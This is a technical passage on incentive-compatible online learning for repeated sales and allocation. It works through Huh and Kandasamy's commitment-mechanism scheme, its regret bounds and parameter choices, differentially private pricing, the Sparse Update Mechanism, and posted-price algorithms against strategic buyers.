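Even when a commitment mechanism exists, it may be too weak to be useful. In the processor example, β falls as the number of users grows, because the draw picks each user less often. With 1,000 users and 1,000 processors, the guaranteed penalty is 1/2,000,000. Huh and Kandasamy acknowledge that designing a good commitment mechanism may not be straightforward, and they give no general method. A planner with a new problem therefore has to find a mechanism and work out its β before knowing whether the scheme is practical.

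## Combining the two parts: the proof, the regret bound and the parameters

Adding a penalty to an ordinary learner does not by itself make lying unprofitable. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.05, a buyer who valued a crate at 1 could gain about 0.06 over the next ten rounds by underreporting once. Reporting 0.75 is enough, because it removes a sale at a price of 1 from the record. She loses only 1/72, or about 0.014, from that report in a round of the nine-price lottery. The dairy would have to run the lottery in about 82% of rounds to deter her. Hedge must therefore learn much more slowly than it would if everyone were honest, and the planner has to work out how slowly.

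### The full procedure

Before the first round, the planner needs a finite class Π of truthful mechanisms, a commitment mechanism with a known penalty gap β, the number of rounds T, and an upper bound on long-sightedness α. From these the planner calculates the step size η and the penalty probability λ, and keeps both fixed. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Hedge draws a candidate from Π, with probabilities proportional to exp(η × past score).
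2. The planner announces a lottery that runs the commitment mechanism with probability λ and the candidate with probability 1 − λ.
3. The agents taking part see the lottery and report their types.
4. The planner draws one of the two mechanisms and runs it on the reports.
5. The planner learns the round's objective and adds to every candidate's score what that candidate would have achieved on these reports.

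For example, the dairy might announce that today's price is $5 with probability 99% and random otherwise. A baker can then tailor her report to the $5 price, so a proof that she will be honest has to allow for this.

### Why honesty is the best plan

Theorem 4.3 of Huh and Kandasamy gives the condition on λ. Suppose utilities lie between −1 and 1, and each of the learner's choices is ε-private in the past reports, with ε at most 1. If

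$$\lambda\beta \ge 4\varepsilon\alpha,$$

then no agent can gain from any plan of lies while the others are truthful. Hedge's choices are 4η-private, so for Hedge the condition is λβ ≥ 16ηα.

Their proof starts with the full list of an agent's reports, corrects the last false one, shows that the correction does not hurt her, and repeats until no false reports are left. This treats the list as fixed in advance, but Rosa may choose today's report after seeing today's candidate. The same argument covers that case if we apply it backwards through the rounds, for every possible history.

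The claim is that Rosa does best to be truthful from now on, whatever has happened so far (including her own lies) and whatever lottery the planner has just announced. In her last round, a lie cannot affect anything that happens to her later. She gains nothing by lying if the announced candidate runs, because it is truthful on its own, and she loses at least β if the commitment mechanism runs, so she does best to tell the truth.

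For an earlier round t, we assume the claim holds for all her later rounds. Then whatever she reports in round t, her best plan afterwards is to be truthful, so we only need to compare lying in round t with telling the truth, with truthful reports afterwards in both cases.

1. In round t, the lie gains nothing under the announced candidate and loses at least β with probability λ. The expected loss is at least λβ, multiplied by the weight w(t) that Rosa puts on this round.
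2. In each later round, the record of past reports differs between the two cases in one entry only. The others report their true types either way, and so does Rosa after round t. The lie can therefore change the probability of any set of candidates by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.
3. Rosa's utility plus 1 lies between 0 and 2, and the lie can raise its expected value by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Since $e^{\varepsilon} \le 1 + 2\varepsilon$ when ε is at most 1, she gains at most 2ε × 2 = 4ε. The commitment mechanism ignores past reports, so the lie doesn't change what she gets from it in later rounds.
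4. The weights of the later rounds she attends add up to at most αw(t). Their sum cannot exceed the total weight from round t onwards. It also cannot exceed w(t) times the number of rounds she attends, because her weights never increase.

Putting these together,

$$\text{net gain from the lie} \;\le\; 4\varepsilon\,\alpha\, w(t) - \lambda\beta\, w(t) \;\le\; 0.$$

Honesty is strictly better even when λβ = 4εα, because the later rounds exclude the current one, so their weights add up to at most (α − 1)w(t).

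The same bound holds however many lies Rosa plans, because each comparison changes only one entry in the record.

### The regret bound

When agents are truthful, the planner loses at most 4ηT + log|Π|/η to Hedge's learning and at most 2λT to the penalty rounds, so

$$\mathrm{Reg} \le 4\eta T + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\eta} + 2\lambda T.$$

The planner wants the smallest λ that keeps agents honest, which is λ = 16ηα/β. η then determines both parameters. A larger η speeds up learning but requires more penalty rounds.

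For Theorem 4.5, Huh and Kandasamy choose

$$\eta = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha T}},\; \frac{\beta}{16\alpha}\right\}.$$

If the first value is smaller, the three terms of the bound become 4√(T/α), √(αT)·log|Π| and 32√(αT)/β. Regret is therefore at most of order

$$\left(\log|\Pi| + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)\sqrt{\alpha T}.$$

The second value caps λ at 1 and takes effect when T is below 256α/β². The planner then runs the commitment mechanism in every round, and the bound holds only because regret can never exceed 2T, which is less than 32√(αT)/β for such T.

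If α grows as $T^h$, the regret grows as $T^{(1+h)/2}$. This is √T for agents with a fixed α and $T^{3/4}$ if α grows as √T. As h approaches 1, the bound approaches linear growth in T and no longer gives a useful guarantee.

The 2024 conference version of Huh and Kandasamy's paper sets η = 1/√(αT) without the cap. With β = 1/72 and α = 10, its formulas give λ of about 3.6 for a million rounds, which is too large to be a probability. They give a valid λ only above about 13.3 million rounds. That version also counts the regret from the penalty rounds as λT instead of 2λT, which changes the constant but not the growth rate.

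### Five prices and 100 million rounds

Suppose a seller chooses among five prices (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), uses the nine-price lottery with β = 1/72, and faces buyers with α = 10. The sales run for 100 million rounds, which is realistic for online advertising but too many for a dairy.

The published formula gives η ≈ 0.000032 and λ ≈ 0.36. The seller would charge a random price in more than a third of all rounds, and the regret bound is about 73% of T. Nearly all of the bound comes from the penalty rounds, since Hedge's terms total only 0.06% of T.

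This choice of η is enough to establish the growth rate, but it doesn't make the bound small. With λ = 16ηα/β, the bound is

$$\left(4 + \frac{32\alpha}{\beta}\right)\eta T + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\eta}.$$

An expression of the form aη + b/η is smallest at η = √(b/a), where it equals 2√(ab). Huh and Kandasamy do not take this step, but it follows directly from their inequality:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{(4 + 32\alpha/\beta)\,T}}, \qquad \mathrm{Reg} \le 2\sqrt{\left(4 + \frac{32\alpha}{\beta}\right) T \log|\Pi|}.$$

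The proof of honesty applies unchanged as long as λ and 4η are both at most 1. In the example, the new η is about 38 times smaller.

| | Published η | η that minimises the bound |
|---|---|---|
| η | 0.000032 | 0.00000084 |
| Penalty probability λ | 36% | 0.96% |
| Bound on the loss from penalty rounds | 72.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Bound on Hedge's own regret | 0.06 million | 1.9 million |
| Total bound | 72.9 million | 3.9 million |
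| Total as a share of T | 73% | 3.9% |

The difference affects revenue as well as the bounds. Suppose every buyer values the item at 1 and reports this truthfully. The lottery earns 0.5 on average instead of 1, so with λ = 0.36 the seller loses about 18% of the possible revenue. With the smaller η, the seller loses about 0.5% to the lottery and about 1.9% to slow learning, or 2.4% in all. Hedge needs about 11 million rounds to become ten times as likely to pick a price of 1 as a price of 0.75.

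Learning would be much faster if nobody had a reason to lie. The formula in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* would set η to about 0.00018, more than 200 times larger, and keep regret below 0.02% of T. Nearly all of the 3.9% therefore comes from making honesty the best plan.

The bound depends heavily on how patient the buyers are. If α is 1,000 instead of 10, the minimised bound rises tenfold to about 39% of T, and λ rises to 9.6%. Improving the commitment mechanism has a smaller effect. Drawing only from the four in-between prices raises β to 1/32 and lowers the bound from 3.9% to 2.6% of T.

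Neither formula gives a useful guarantee for short runs. The seller's revenue per round lies between 0 and 1, so regret over T rounds is at most T, and a bound above T adds no information. In this example, the bound with the published parameters falls below T only after about 53 million rounds, and the minimised bound after about 150,000.

Reducing λ also shrinks the penalty that keeps buyers honest. The smallest expected loss from a lie is λβ, which falls from about 0.005 to about 0.00013. For a crate worth $10, the loss falls from about 5 cents to about an eighth of a cent. The possible gain from lying shrinks with it, so honesty is still the best plan. A person might not notice such a small loss, but bidding software that handles millions of auctions could detect it.

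The formulas also require T in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes a version of Hedge that achieves the best possible order of regret without knowing T, using a step size that shrinks as 1/√t in round t. Huh and Kandasamy do not treat this version, but their incentive argument extends to it. If the step size never rises, a report has no more influence on later choices than it would if the step size stayed at its current value, so the planner can set each round's λ from that round's η. The cap on η still applies in the early rounds.

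### Smaller constants

The 16 in the condition λβ ≥ 16ηα could be replaced by 2, because the general privacy argument covers worse cases than Hedge can produce. Changing one report moves each candidate's score by at most 2, up or down. The odds that Hedge picks a candidate from any given group therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{4\eta}$, so the probability changes by at most tanh(η), which is less than η.

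The most a lie could do, then, is shift η of probability from candidates that give an agent −1 to candidates that give her 1. That is worth at most 2η per later round, whereas the general argument allows 16η. Honesty is therefore the best plan whenever λβ ≥ 2ηα, and the minimised bound becomes

$$2\sqrt{\left(4 + \frac{4\alpha}{\beta}\right) T \log|\Pi|}.$$

In the example this is about 1.4% of T, with λ of 0.34%.

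The bound can be reduced further for sales, because a truthful buyer's utility and the seller's revenue both lie between 0 and 1, not between −1 and 1. The possible gain per later round falls to η/2, the loss from a penalty round is at most 1, and the bound falls to about 0.48% of T. Huh and Kandasamy's paper contains neither refinement.

A planner should also simulate the scheme before using it. Huh and Kandasamy report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how far regret falls below the bound on realistic data or how people respond to the lottery.

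### Clinics, permits and processors

Huh and Kandasamy apply Theorem 4.5 to three problems by substituting the size of each class and the penalty gap of each commitment mechanism. Minimising over η improves all three rates, because the bound then depends on the square root of the product of log|Π| and 1/β instead of on their sum. The last column gives the number of rounds after which the minimised bound, with the original factor of 16, guarantees an average regret of at most 0.05 per round when α = 10. Each objective is scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

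| Problem | Published regret, times $T^{(1+h)/2}$ | After minimising over η | Example | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k clinics on a street with m + 1 points | k log m + m² | m√(k log m) | 3 clinics, 6 points | 69 million |
| Permits for n firms, each with its own reserve price | n log m + m² | m√(n log m) | 20 firms, 11 prices | 10 billion |
| k processors shared by n users | n log k + nk | n√(k log k) | 4 users, 8 processors | 200 million |

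An additional clinic adds only about log m to the published bound. A finer grid increases the bound more, because agents lose less by telling small lies, which requires a weaker learner or more penalty rounds.

A council that moves its clinics once a day would need about 190,000 years to complete 69 million rounds. With the smaller constants, and with distances measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it would need about 1.1 million days, or 3,000 years. For such a council, the theorem guarantees honest reporting from the first day but almost nothing about how well the clinics will be placed. The regret guarantee is useful in automated markets, where a planner may run millions of rounds in a day.

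### How much of the regret is unavoidable

Some regret would remain even if every report were true. Suppose the seller's class contains prices of 0.5 and 1, and a fair coin decides each day whether the baker's value is 0.5 or 1. Charging 0.5 always earns 0.5, and charging 1 earns 1 on half the days, so no price earns more than 0.5 a day on average. Over T days, though, the value may be 1 on more than half the days, and then a price of 1 would have earned more. On average, the better of the two prices in hindsight earns about 0.2√T more than any seller, or about 2,000 more when T is 100 million. Since this is an average over coin tosses, at least one fixed sequence of values makes the regret that large.

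When there are more candidates, the winner benefits more from luck. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves an explicit lower bound for any learner with any number of candidates. The 2018 paper on Hedge notes that no algorithm, including Hedge, can improve on the order √(T log|Π|). According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, Kleinberg and Leighton showed that no seller who posts prices can guarantee regret below order √T, even when one-time buyers' values are independent draws from one distribution.

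Long-sighted agents add a second limit, the α/4 from the earlier section on manipulation. The two limits together leave a gap below the upper bound of order √(αT):

| Growth of α | Regret no scheme can avoid | Regret that Huh and Kandasamy guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{5/8}$ |
| $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{7/8}$ |
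| $T$ | $T$ | No useful guarantee |

The guarantee and the lower bounds grow at the same rate when α is constant, and the gap between them is widest when α grows as √T. With 100 million rounds and α = 10,000, the lower bounds are of order 10,000, but the guarantee is of order a million before counting the factors for β and |Π|. Huh and Kandasamy's results do not rule out a scheme with regret of order √T + α. Their lower bound doesn't involve β, so it does not show whether a weak penalty raises regret in every scheme or only in schemes of this kind.

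Even where the growth rates match, the constants differ greatly. In the example with five prices, the limits are about 2,000 and 2.5, while the best of the bounds above is about 480,000.

Methods built for sellers do better in some special cases. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) comes closest to matching a lower bound, for a single buyer whose value never changes and who discounts at a constant rate. The seller keeps an interval that contains the value and offers either the whole item or a fraction of it at a lower price. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8, the buyer can have 60% of the item for 0.24 or all of it for 0.48. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 gains 0.12 either way. Buyers with higher values prefer the whole item and those with lower values prefer the fraction, so the choice halves the interval.

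To stop the buyer from misleading the search, the seller repeats each menu until the buyer's discounted future gain from misleading it is smaller than what she loses by doing so. Regret is then of the order of the sum of the buyer's discount weights, which matches the lower bound and does not grow with T. If the seller can only post prices, regret grows at least as fast as log log T, even against a myopic buyer. The result doesn't extend to arbitrary sequences of values, where the √T regret from the coin-tossing example applies.

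Amin and colleagues obtained a regret bound that grows more slowly than Huh and Kandasamy's, for a buyer whose values are independent draws from one distribution. Their seller works in phases, each twice as long as the previous one. In each phase, the seller tries every price for a fixed number of rounds and then charges the best one until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie once the trials end, because her responses then don't affect later prices. To lie during the trials, she must give up purchases now for lower prices that may come much later.

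If the sum of the buyer's discount weights grows as $T^h$, this seller's regret grows as about $T^{\sqrt h}$, which is slower than $T^{(1+h)/2}$ for every h below 1. But the constant depends on the distribution and becomes very large when two prices earn nearly the same revenue. For a buyer with a fixed value, the simpler algorithm starts at a price of 1 and lowers it slightly after each refusal. Its regret grows as $T^{1/2+h}$, which is sublinear only if h is below 1/2.

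When an adversary may choose the values, the 2018 auction method of Liu, Huang and Wang has the same order of regret as Huh and Kandasamy's for discrete values, up to logarithmic factors. For continuous values, its regret grows as $T^{(3+h)/4}$. Huh and Kandasamy caution that these rates are not directly comparable with theirs, because the earlier papers measure regret against strategic buyers and guarantee something other than exact truthfulness. The regret bound for Huh and Kandasamy's later pricing method, published in 2025, still has a term proportional to $T$.

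## Accepting nearly truthful bids in repeated sales

When a buyer's value can be any number, a lie of size δ costs her only about δ²/2 in a random-price round, so the penalty gap β is zero and the exact scheme, which needs a positive gap, does not work. A seller can round values to a grid, as before. Alternatively, it can accept untruthful bids but limit how far they stray from the buyer's value, because a bid that is five cents too low loses about five cents of revenue.

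In this section, ε is the accuracy, roughly the share of the highest possible revenue that the seller is willing to give up, and φ is the privacy level, which earlier sections called ε. Values and prices lie between 0 and 1.

### Strategic regret and its two parts

Once bids are only close to the truth, the relevant measure is the strategic regret of Amin and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{SReg} = \max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} p\,\mathbf{1}[\theta_t \ge p] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,(\text{revenue from buyers who pursue their own long-run gain}).$$

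With several buyers, Huh and Kandasamy evaluate the second term at the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the seller.

Huang and colleagues split this quantity in two. Let OPT(values) be the revenue of the best fixed price on the true values, and OPT(bids) the same on the bids. Then

$$\mathrm{SReg} = \underbrace{\mathrm{OPT(values)} - \mathrm{OPT(bids)}}_{\text{game-theoretic regret}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{OPT(bids)} - \text{revenue}}_{\text{learning regret}}.$$

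The baker who bid 0.25 for 100 days for crates worth 1 caused a learning regret of 0.25 and a game-theoretic regret of 75. Any good learner keeps the learning regret small, whatever the bids. The game-theoretic regret is at most δT if no bid is more than δ below its value. The difficulty is keeping δ small while the prices still respond to the bids.

### Hiding each bid in noise

The simplest setting of Huang and colleagues has one bidder a day. Bidders may return, and their values may follow any sequence. Each bidder must bid before she sees the price, and she learns nothing about days on which she was absent. Each day the seller does the following:

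1. With probability ε, it draws a price uniformly from the grid 0, ε, 2ε, ..., 1.
2. Otherwise, it picks the grid price whose total revenue on past bids, plus random noise, is highest. Learning theorists call this rule "follow the perturbed leader".
3. It receives the bid, sells if the bid is at least the price, and adds the bid to the totals.

The random prices make large lies expensive. If a bidder bids more than 2ε below her value, at least one grid price is above her bid and at least ε below her value. When that price comes up, she misses a gain of at least ε, so the low bid costs her at least ε³/2 on average.

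The noise limits what a buyer can gain later by influencing prices. Hedge's randomness is not enough here, because other buyers may change their bids in response to those prices. Huang and colleagues therefore add noise directly to the stored totals.

The seller keeps totals for blocks of days. To find the total up to day 14, the seller adds the totals for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. A bid made on day 13 enters only the blocks that end on days 13, 14, 16, 32, 64 and so on, which is at most about log₂ T blocks. The seller draws separate noise for each block before the first sale, and the noise needed to hide a bid grows only with powers of log T. If the seller instead drew fresh noise for every day's total, the noise would have to grow as √T, because each bid appears in all the later totals.

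The seller works only from noisy blocks, in which the noise already masks the day-13 bid. Later prices, other buyers' reactions to them, and the resulting bids depend on that bid only through these blocks. A computation that never returns to the original data cannot undo differential privacy, so one false bid changes the bidder's best achievable future utility by a factor of at most $e^{\varphi}$, plus φ, even if everyone reacts to the prices. The proof requires that nobody else sees what happened on day 13, so it does not cover a seller who publishes each day's bid or sale.

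A bidder with long-sightedness α who bids more than 2ε away from her value loses at least ε³/2 now and gains less than 2φα in later rounds. Setting φ = ε³/(4α) makes the gain smaller than the loss, so every bid stays within 2ε of its value. Total regret is then of order εT, provided T is at least about α/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the smallest ε that satisfies this condition, regret is of order $\alpha^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

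The constants are large. For ε = 0.1 and α = 10, φ is 0.000025. Over 100 million rounds, the formula for the noise gives each block a standard deviation of about 170 million, which is more than the seller could earn in the whole run. The bound on the loss from noise falls below a tenth of T only after about 75 billion rounds. Even then, a bid for a $10 item may differ from the buyer's true value by as much as $2.

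Regret is also of order T^(3/4) for a seller who posts a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts, compared with T^(2/3) when buyers never return. A buyer who refuses a price of 0.4 for an item worth 0.6 loses 0.2 for certain, so lies at prices far from her value cost her much more, and φ can rise to ε/(2α). But the seller now learns about only one price a day. It estimates each price's revenue by dividing what it earned by the probability of having posted that price. These estimates vary so much that they need far more noise, which cancels the benefit of the larger φ.

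### Many bidders competing for many copies

Competition gives bidders another way to manipulate. Suppose Rosa and Tom are among n bidders for c identical crates each day. Rosa's bid affects whether Tom gets a crate today and what he pays, so he may bid differently tomorrow. Noise in the learner does not hide the effect of Rosa's bid, because Tom sees his own result.

Huang and colleagues therefore randomise the auction too, using an algorithm that Justin Hsu and colleagues designed for private allocation. It satisfies *joint differential privacy*, which means that the results of all the other bidders taken together depend very little on Rosa's bid, although her own result may depend on it fully. The algorithm picks roughly the c highest bidders, leaves a few crates unsold, and produces an approximate competitive price. The seller offers each chosen bidder a crate at the higher of that price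 and the learned reserve price. With probability ε, the seller instead offers crates to c random bidders at a random price.

Each bidder receives a random offer with probability only c/n, so the penalty for underbidding by more than 2ε shrinks to ε³c/(2n). The approximate auction is not quite truthful even on a single day, because overbidding can sometimes benefit a bidder. The proof limits only underbidding, which is the kind of misreporting that lowers revenue.

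Theorem 4.1 guarantees regret of at most εcT against the best fixed reserve price if, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$T \ge \frac{\alpha n}{c\,\varepsilon^{4.5}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c \ge \frac{\sqrt{\alpha n}}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

The condition on c is hard to meet. With ε = 0.1, α = 10 and 10,000 bidders a day, the seller needs about 316,000 crates a day, so nobody has to compete for one. The condition allows fewer crates than bidders only if n exceeds α/ε⁶, which is 10 million here. The theorem proves that learning is possible in very large markets, but it is of little use to a seller with a few dozen regular bidders.

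### Learning from a few secret rounds

Huh and Kandasamy limit the influence of bids on later prices without adding noise. Their *Sparse Update Mechanism*, which they presented at a learning theory conference in February 2026, gives a few bids full influence and the rest none, and no buyer knows which bids have influence.

One buyer comes each round. The seller sets prices with a formula based on features of the sale, as in the contextual pricing problem described earlier, though the method works with any no-regret learner. Each round has four steps:

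1. The seller privately decides how to price. With probability ε it draws a random price from a very fine grid, and otherwise it follows the learner.
2. The buyer submits a sealed bid without knowing the price.
3. The seller reveals the price and sells if the bid is at least that high. Only the buyer and the seller know the bid and whether a sale took place.
4. The seller privately tosses an *update coin* that comes up heads with probability ρ. It passes the round to the learner only on heads.

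The seller tosses the update coin after the bid, so a buyer cannot save her lies for the rounds that count.

Lemma 6 measures the cost of a lie under the random price. If the grid has spacing s, a bid that is d away from the value loses at least

$$\frac{(d - 2s)^2}{2(1+s)} \quad \text{for } d > 2s$$

compared with the true value rounded down to the grid. This is the familiar d²/2 with a correction for the grid. Since s is at most 1/T², the correction is negligible in a long run, and the steps below leave it out.

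Lemma 7 shows that bids stay close to values in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in some equilibrium a buyer sometimes bids more than d away from her value. She could instead bid her true value whenever she would have made such a bid, and afterwards behave exactly as if she had made the original bid. Let γ be her discount factor and H = γ/(1 − γ) the total weight of all later rounds relative to the present one.

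1. In the current round, the new plan gains at least εd²/2 on average from the random price. It loses nothing at the learner's price, because no bid does better than the truth against a price that is already fixed.
2. If the update coin comes up tails, the learner never receives the bid, and no other buyer sees it or its result. She carries on as she would have anyway, so every later round is unchanged.
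3. If the coin comes up heads, anything may change. Her utility in a round lies between −1 and 1, so she loses at most 2H in later rounds. This happens with probability ρ.
4. The new plan is therefore better whenever εd²/2 exceeds 2ρH, which cannot happen in an equilibrium.

It follows that no equilibrium bid is more than 2√(ρH/ε) from the value. The published lemma has looser constants and gives about twice that distance. Huh and Kandasamy set

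$$\rho = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\varepsilon^3}{2048\,H}\right\},$$

which keeps every bid within ε/4 of its value, with room to spare.

The argument covers all equilibria because it assumes nothing about what the other buyers do. In the earlier example, Rosa and Tom each gained $600 by bidding $5 for crates worth $10, each threatening to bid truthfully if the other broke the arrangement. Suppose they come on alternate days to a dairy that uses this mechanism with ε = 0.1. Tom cannot see Rosa's bid, and a higher bid from her almost never changes a price, so he would almost never have reason to carry out his threat. Bidding $5 costs her about 12 cents a round on average, while any later gain from it is worth at most about a thousandth of a cent. The model does not cover buyers who show each other their receipts.

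The guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, so at least one must exist. One does, possibly with randomised bids, because the mechanism rounds all bids to the grid and the game therefore has finitely many moves. Huh and Kandasamy also allow values to respond to past public prices, which their 2024 scheme does not. For example, a firm may value an item more after a run of low prices.

### What the sparse updates cost

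With Hedge as the learner, Theorem 5 bounds strategic regret by a constant times

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\sqrt{H}}{\varepsilon^{5/2}}\right)\sqrt{T \log(T/\varepsilon)} + \varepsilon T.$$

The factor ε^(−5/2) combines two effects. The number of candidate pricing rules grows so fast as ε shrinks that the square root of its logarithm contributes 1/ε. The learner also sees only about ρT rounds, which multiplies its regret by 1/√ρ, or about ε^(−3/2)√H. In the last term, the seller loses up to εT from random prices, up to ¾εT from approximating the best pricing rule, and less than ¼εT from inaccurate bids. Together these losses can reach almost 2εT, which at ε = 0.25 is half of the most the seller could earn.

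A smaller ε shrinks that term but makes updates rarer. The table shows the update rate that the proof prescribes.

| Accuracy ε | Discount factor γ | One update in | Expected updates in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 131,072 rounds | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.2 million rounds | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 million rounds | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18.4 million rounds | 0.05 |

In the last row, a seller with a million sales has a 95% chance of never learning from any bid. Even if the seller only has to choose among 11 prices, the Hedge bound used earlier guarantees an average regret of 0.1 per round only after about 480 updates. That would take nearly nine billion sales, not counting the extra error from learning on a random sample.

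Selling more often does not increase the expected number of updates within a buyer's horizon, because γ applies to each round. If a buyer looks about a week ahead, doubling the number of auctions per week doubles H and halves ρ, so the expected number stays at ρH = ε³/2048. At ε = 0.25, that is one update per 131,072 horizons, or about one every 2,500 years if the horizon is a week. The result does not cover buyers who never discount, even if they appear only a few times.

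The published rate is lower than the proof requires. By the four steps above, ρ = ε³/(64H) would already keep bids within ε/4 of their values. This rate, which Huh and Kandasamy do not calculate, is 32 times the published one and gives one update in 576,000 rounds for the last row. That is still too low for most sellers. The exact scheme from the previous section does much better where it applies. With five possible values and α = 10, its sharpest bound was about 0.48% of T after 100 million rounds. In that time, the Sparse Update Mechanism with ε = 0.1 and the published rate would make about five updates.

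A seller could still use the mechanism with a much higher ρ chosen by simulation, but the theorem would no longer apply. A seller with only a list of prices can also let ε shrink as T^(−1/5), which balances the terms of the bound and gives regret of order T^(4/5). With pricing formulas based on many features, ε shrinks as T^(−1/7) and the regret is of order T^(6/7), but the running time is no longer polynomial, as the hardness result implies.

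### One buyer whose value never changes

Regret can be thousands of times smaller if the buyer has the same value v in every round. The best fixed price is then v, and strategic regret is Tv minus the seller's revenue.

Amin and colleagues' Monotone algorithm starts with a price of 1 and multiplies the price by β = √T/(1 + √T) after each refusal (this β is not the penalty gap). They prove that a buyer who plays her best response refuses for a while and then accepts in every remaining round.

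For example, suppose a crate is always worth 0.6 to the baker, she discounts at 0.9 a day, and there are a million days. Each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. When she refuses, she gives up that day's gain but gets the reduction on all later crates, so she keeps refusing until the price is about 0.9% below her value. She refuses 521 times and then pays 0.594 every day. The seller's regret is about 6,200, or 1% of the 600,000 it could have earned. Nearly all of this regret comes from the slightly low price, not the refusals.

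A binary search would find the buyer's value much faster if she were honest. But suppose her value is 1 and she refuses the opening price of 0.5. The search never again offers a price above 0.5, so this one lie costs the seller at least half of the revenue it could have earned in the remaining rounds.

Choosing the price cuts more carefully does not help much. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, prove that if an algorithm only lowers its price until the first sale and then keeps it, its regret is at least about √T/4 for some value, even against an honest buyer. An algorithm that avoids many refusals by cutting the price in large steps can end up with a final price well below the buyer's value.

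Their own algorithm starts from a fast search that Kleinberg and Leighton designed for honest buyers. The search keeps an interval that contains the buyer's value and raises the price through it in equal steps until the buyer refuses. The value must then lie within the last step, which becomes the new interval, and the search squares the step size. The widths of successive intervals are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, so six phases are enough for a million rounds. Most offers end in a sale, and each sale price is below the value by at most the interval's width. Each phase therefore adds only a small constant to the regret, and total regret over T rounds grows as log log T.

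To deal with strategic buyers, Mohri and Muñoz Medina repeat every refused price until the buyer has refused it r times. A buyer who lies to get a lower price must first go without the item for r rounds, and by then she has discounted the benefit heavily. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and r = 50, a buyer who refuses a price values the item at most about 0.05 above it. With r = 100, the margin is about 0.00025.

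Their bound on regret is

$$(vr + 1)\big(\lceil \log_2 \log_2 T \rceil + 1\big) + \frac{(1+\gamma)\,\gamma^r\, T}{2(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^r)}.$$

For the baker with value 0.6, r = 114 gives at most about 474, compared with 6,200 for Monotone. Since r must grow with log T, regret is of order log T · log log T for a fixed discount factor. The new algorithm also had far lower regret than Monotone in simulations, but the simulated buyers could lie only by choosing a false value to imitate, and real buyers have more ways to lie.

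Both algorithms need to know T. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) studies sellers who do not know T and analyses PRRFES, an algorithm from earlier work. Without an end date, a seller who repeats refused prices a fixed number of times and treats the refusals as final can lose a constant amount per round, because a buyer whose value is barely above the price gives up almost nothing by refusing and then pays less for ever. PRRFES therefore goes back to refused prices and tries higher ones again, but it never goes below a price the buyer has accepted.

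Drutsa bounds its regret by C(log₂ log₂ T + 2), where C depends on v and on the buyer's discounting but not on T. For the baker, r = 29 repetitions are enough and C is 21.4, so regret is at most about 135 over a million rounds and 157 over a trillion. This growth rate matches the previous section's log log T limit for posted prices. Drutsa also constructs a version that starts at zero and never lowers its price, so the buyer can't get a lower price by refusing. This version's guarantee requires a discount factor above about 0.618.

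### Why a constant value makes learning cheaper

When the baker's value is constant, each honest answer permanently narrows the interval that can contain it. If she buys at 0.5 today, her value is at least 0.5 for the rest of the run. When values vary, a sale at 0.5 is only one observation, and the seller has to estimate how often each price would sell. This takes far more data, and regret of order √T is then unavoidable, as the coin-tossing example in the previous section showed.

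Deterring lies is also cheaper when the buyer's value is fixed. The seller can repeat a question, because an honest buyer would give the same answer each time, and a buyer who keeps up a lie loses by it in every repetition. With changing values, a second refusal might be honest, so the seller cannot treat the repetitions as one question and must deter a lie in the round when the buyer tells it. The search also includes few questions where a buyer could gain by lying. The baker's six phases contain only six refusals, and the seller can spend about a hundred rounds on each. A general learner uses every bid, so it must guard against manipulation in every round.

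These savings disappear if the assumption is even slightly wrong. Suppose the baker's value is 0.4 for the first 114 days, while her oven is broken, and 1 from then on. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's seller opens at 0.5, receives 114 honest refusals, and never charges more than 0.5 again, which costs it at least half of its revenue. Drutsa's algorithms fail when the value falls instead. If the baker accepts a price of 0.5 and her value later drops to 0.4 for good, they never sell to her again. A seller using one of these algorithms should restart the search from time to time, since each search loses little revenue.

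### Choosing a method

If values naturally fall on a coarse grid, an exactly truthful mechanism is usually better, because its regret grows more slowly than that of the approximate methods for changing values and has smaller constants. The approximate methods are worth considering when rounding values would lose too much, or when the seller fears that buyers will settle on an equilibrium that favors them. The growth rates below are for a fixed α and ignore logarithmic factors, except in the last row.

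| Method | Suitable when | Buyers' behaviour | Growth of regret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge with a commitment mechanism | Types lie on a coarse grid, in sales or other problems | Exact truth is an equilibrium | T^(1/2) | Other equilibria may be bad for the planner |
| Noisy leader of Huang and colleagues, one bidder a day | Values can be any number, and bidders see only their own results | Bids within 2ε of values | T^(3/4) | Needs billions of rounds with the proof's constants |
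| Its version for many bidders | Very many bidders and copies each day | Underbidding of at most 2ε | At most εcT when the market is large enough | Competition matters only with millions of bidders |
| Sparse Update Mechanism of Huh and Kandasamy | Every buyer discounts, and the seller wants protection in all Nash equilibria | Bids within ε/4 of values | T^(4/5) for a list of prices; a term in εT for pricing formulas | Almost never updates at the proven rate |
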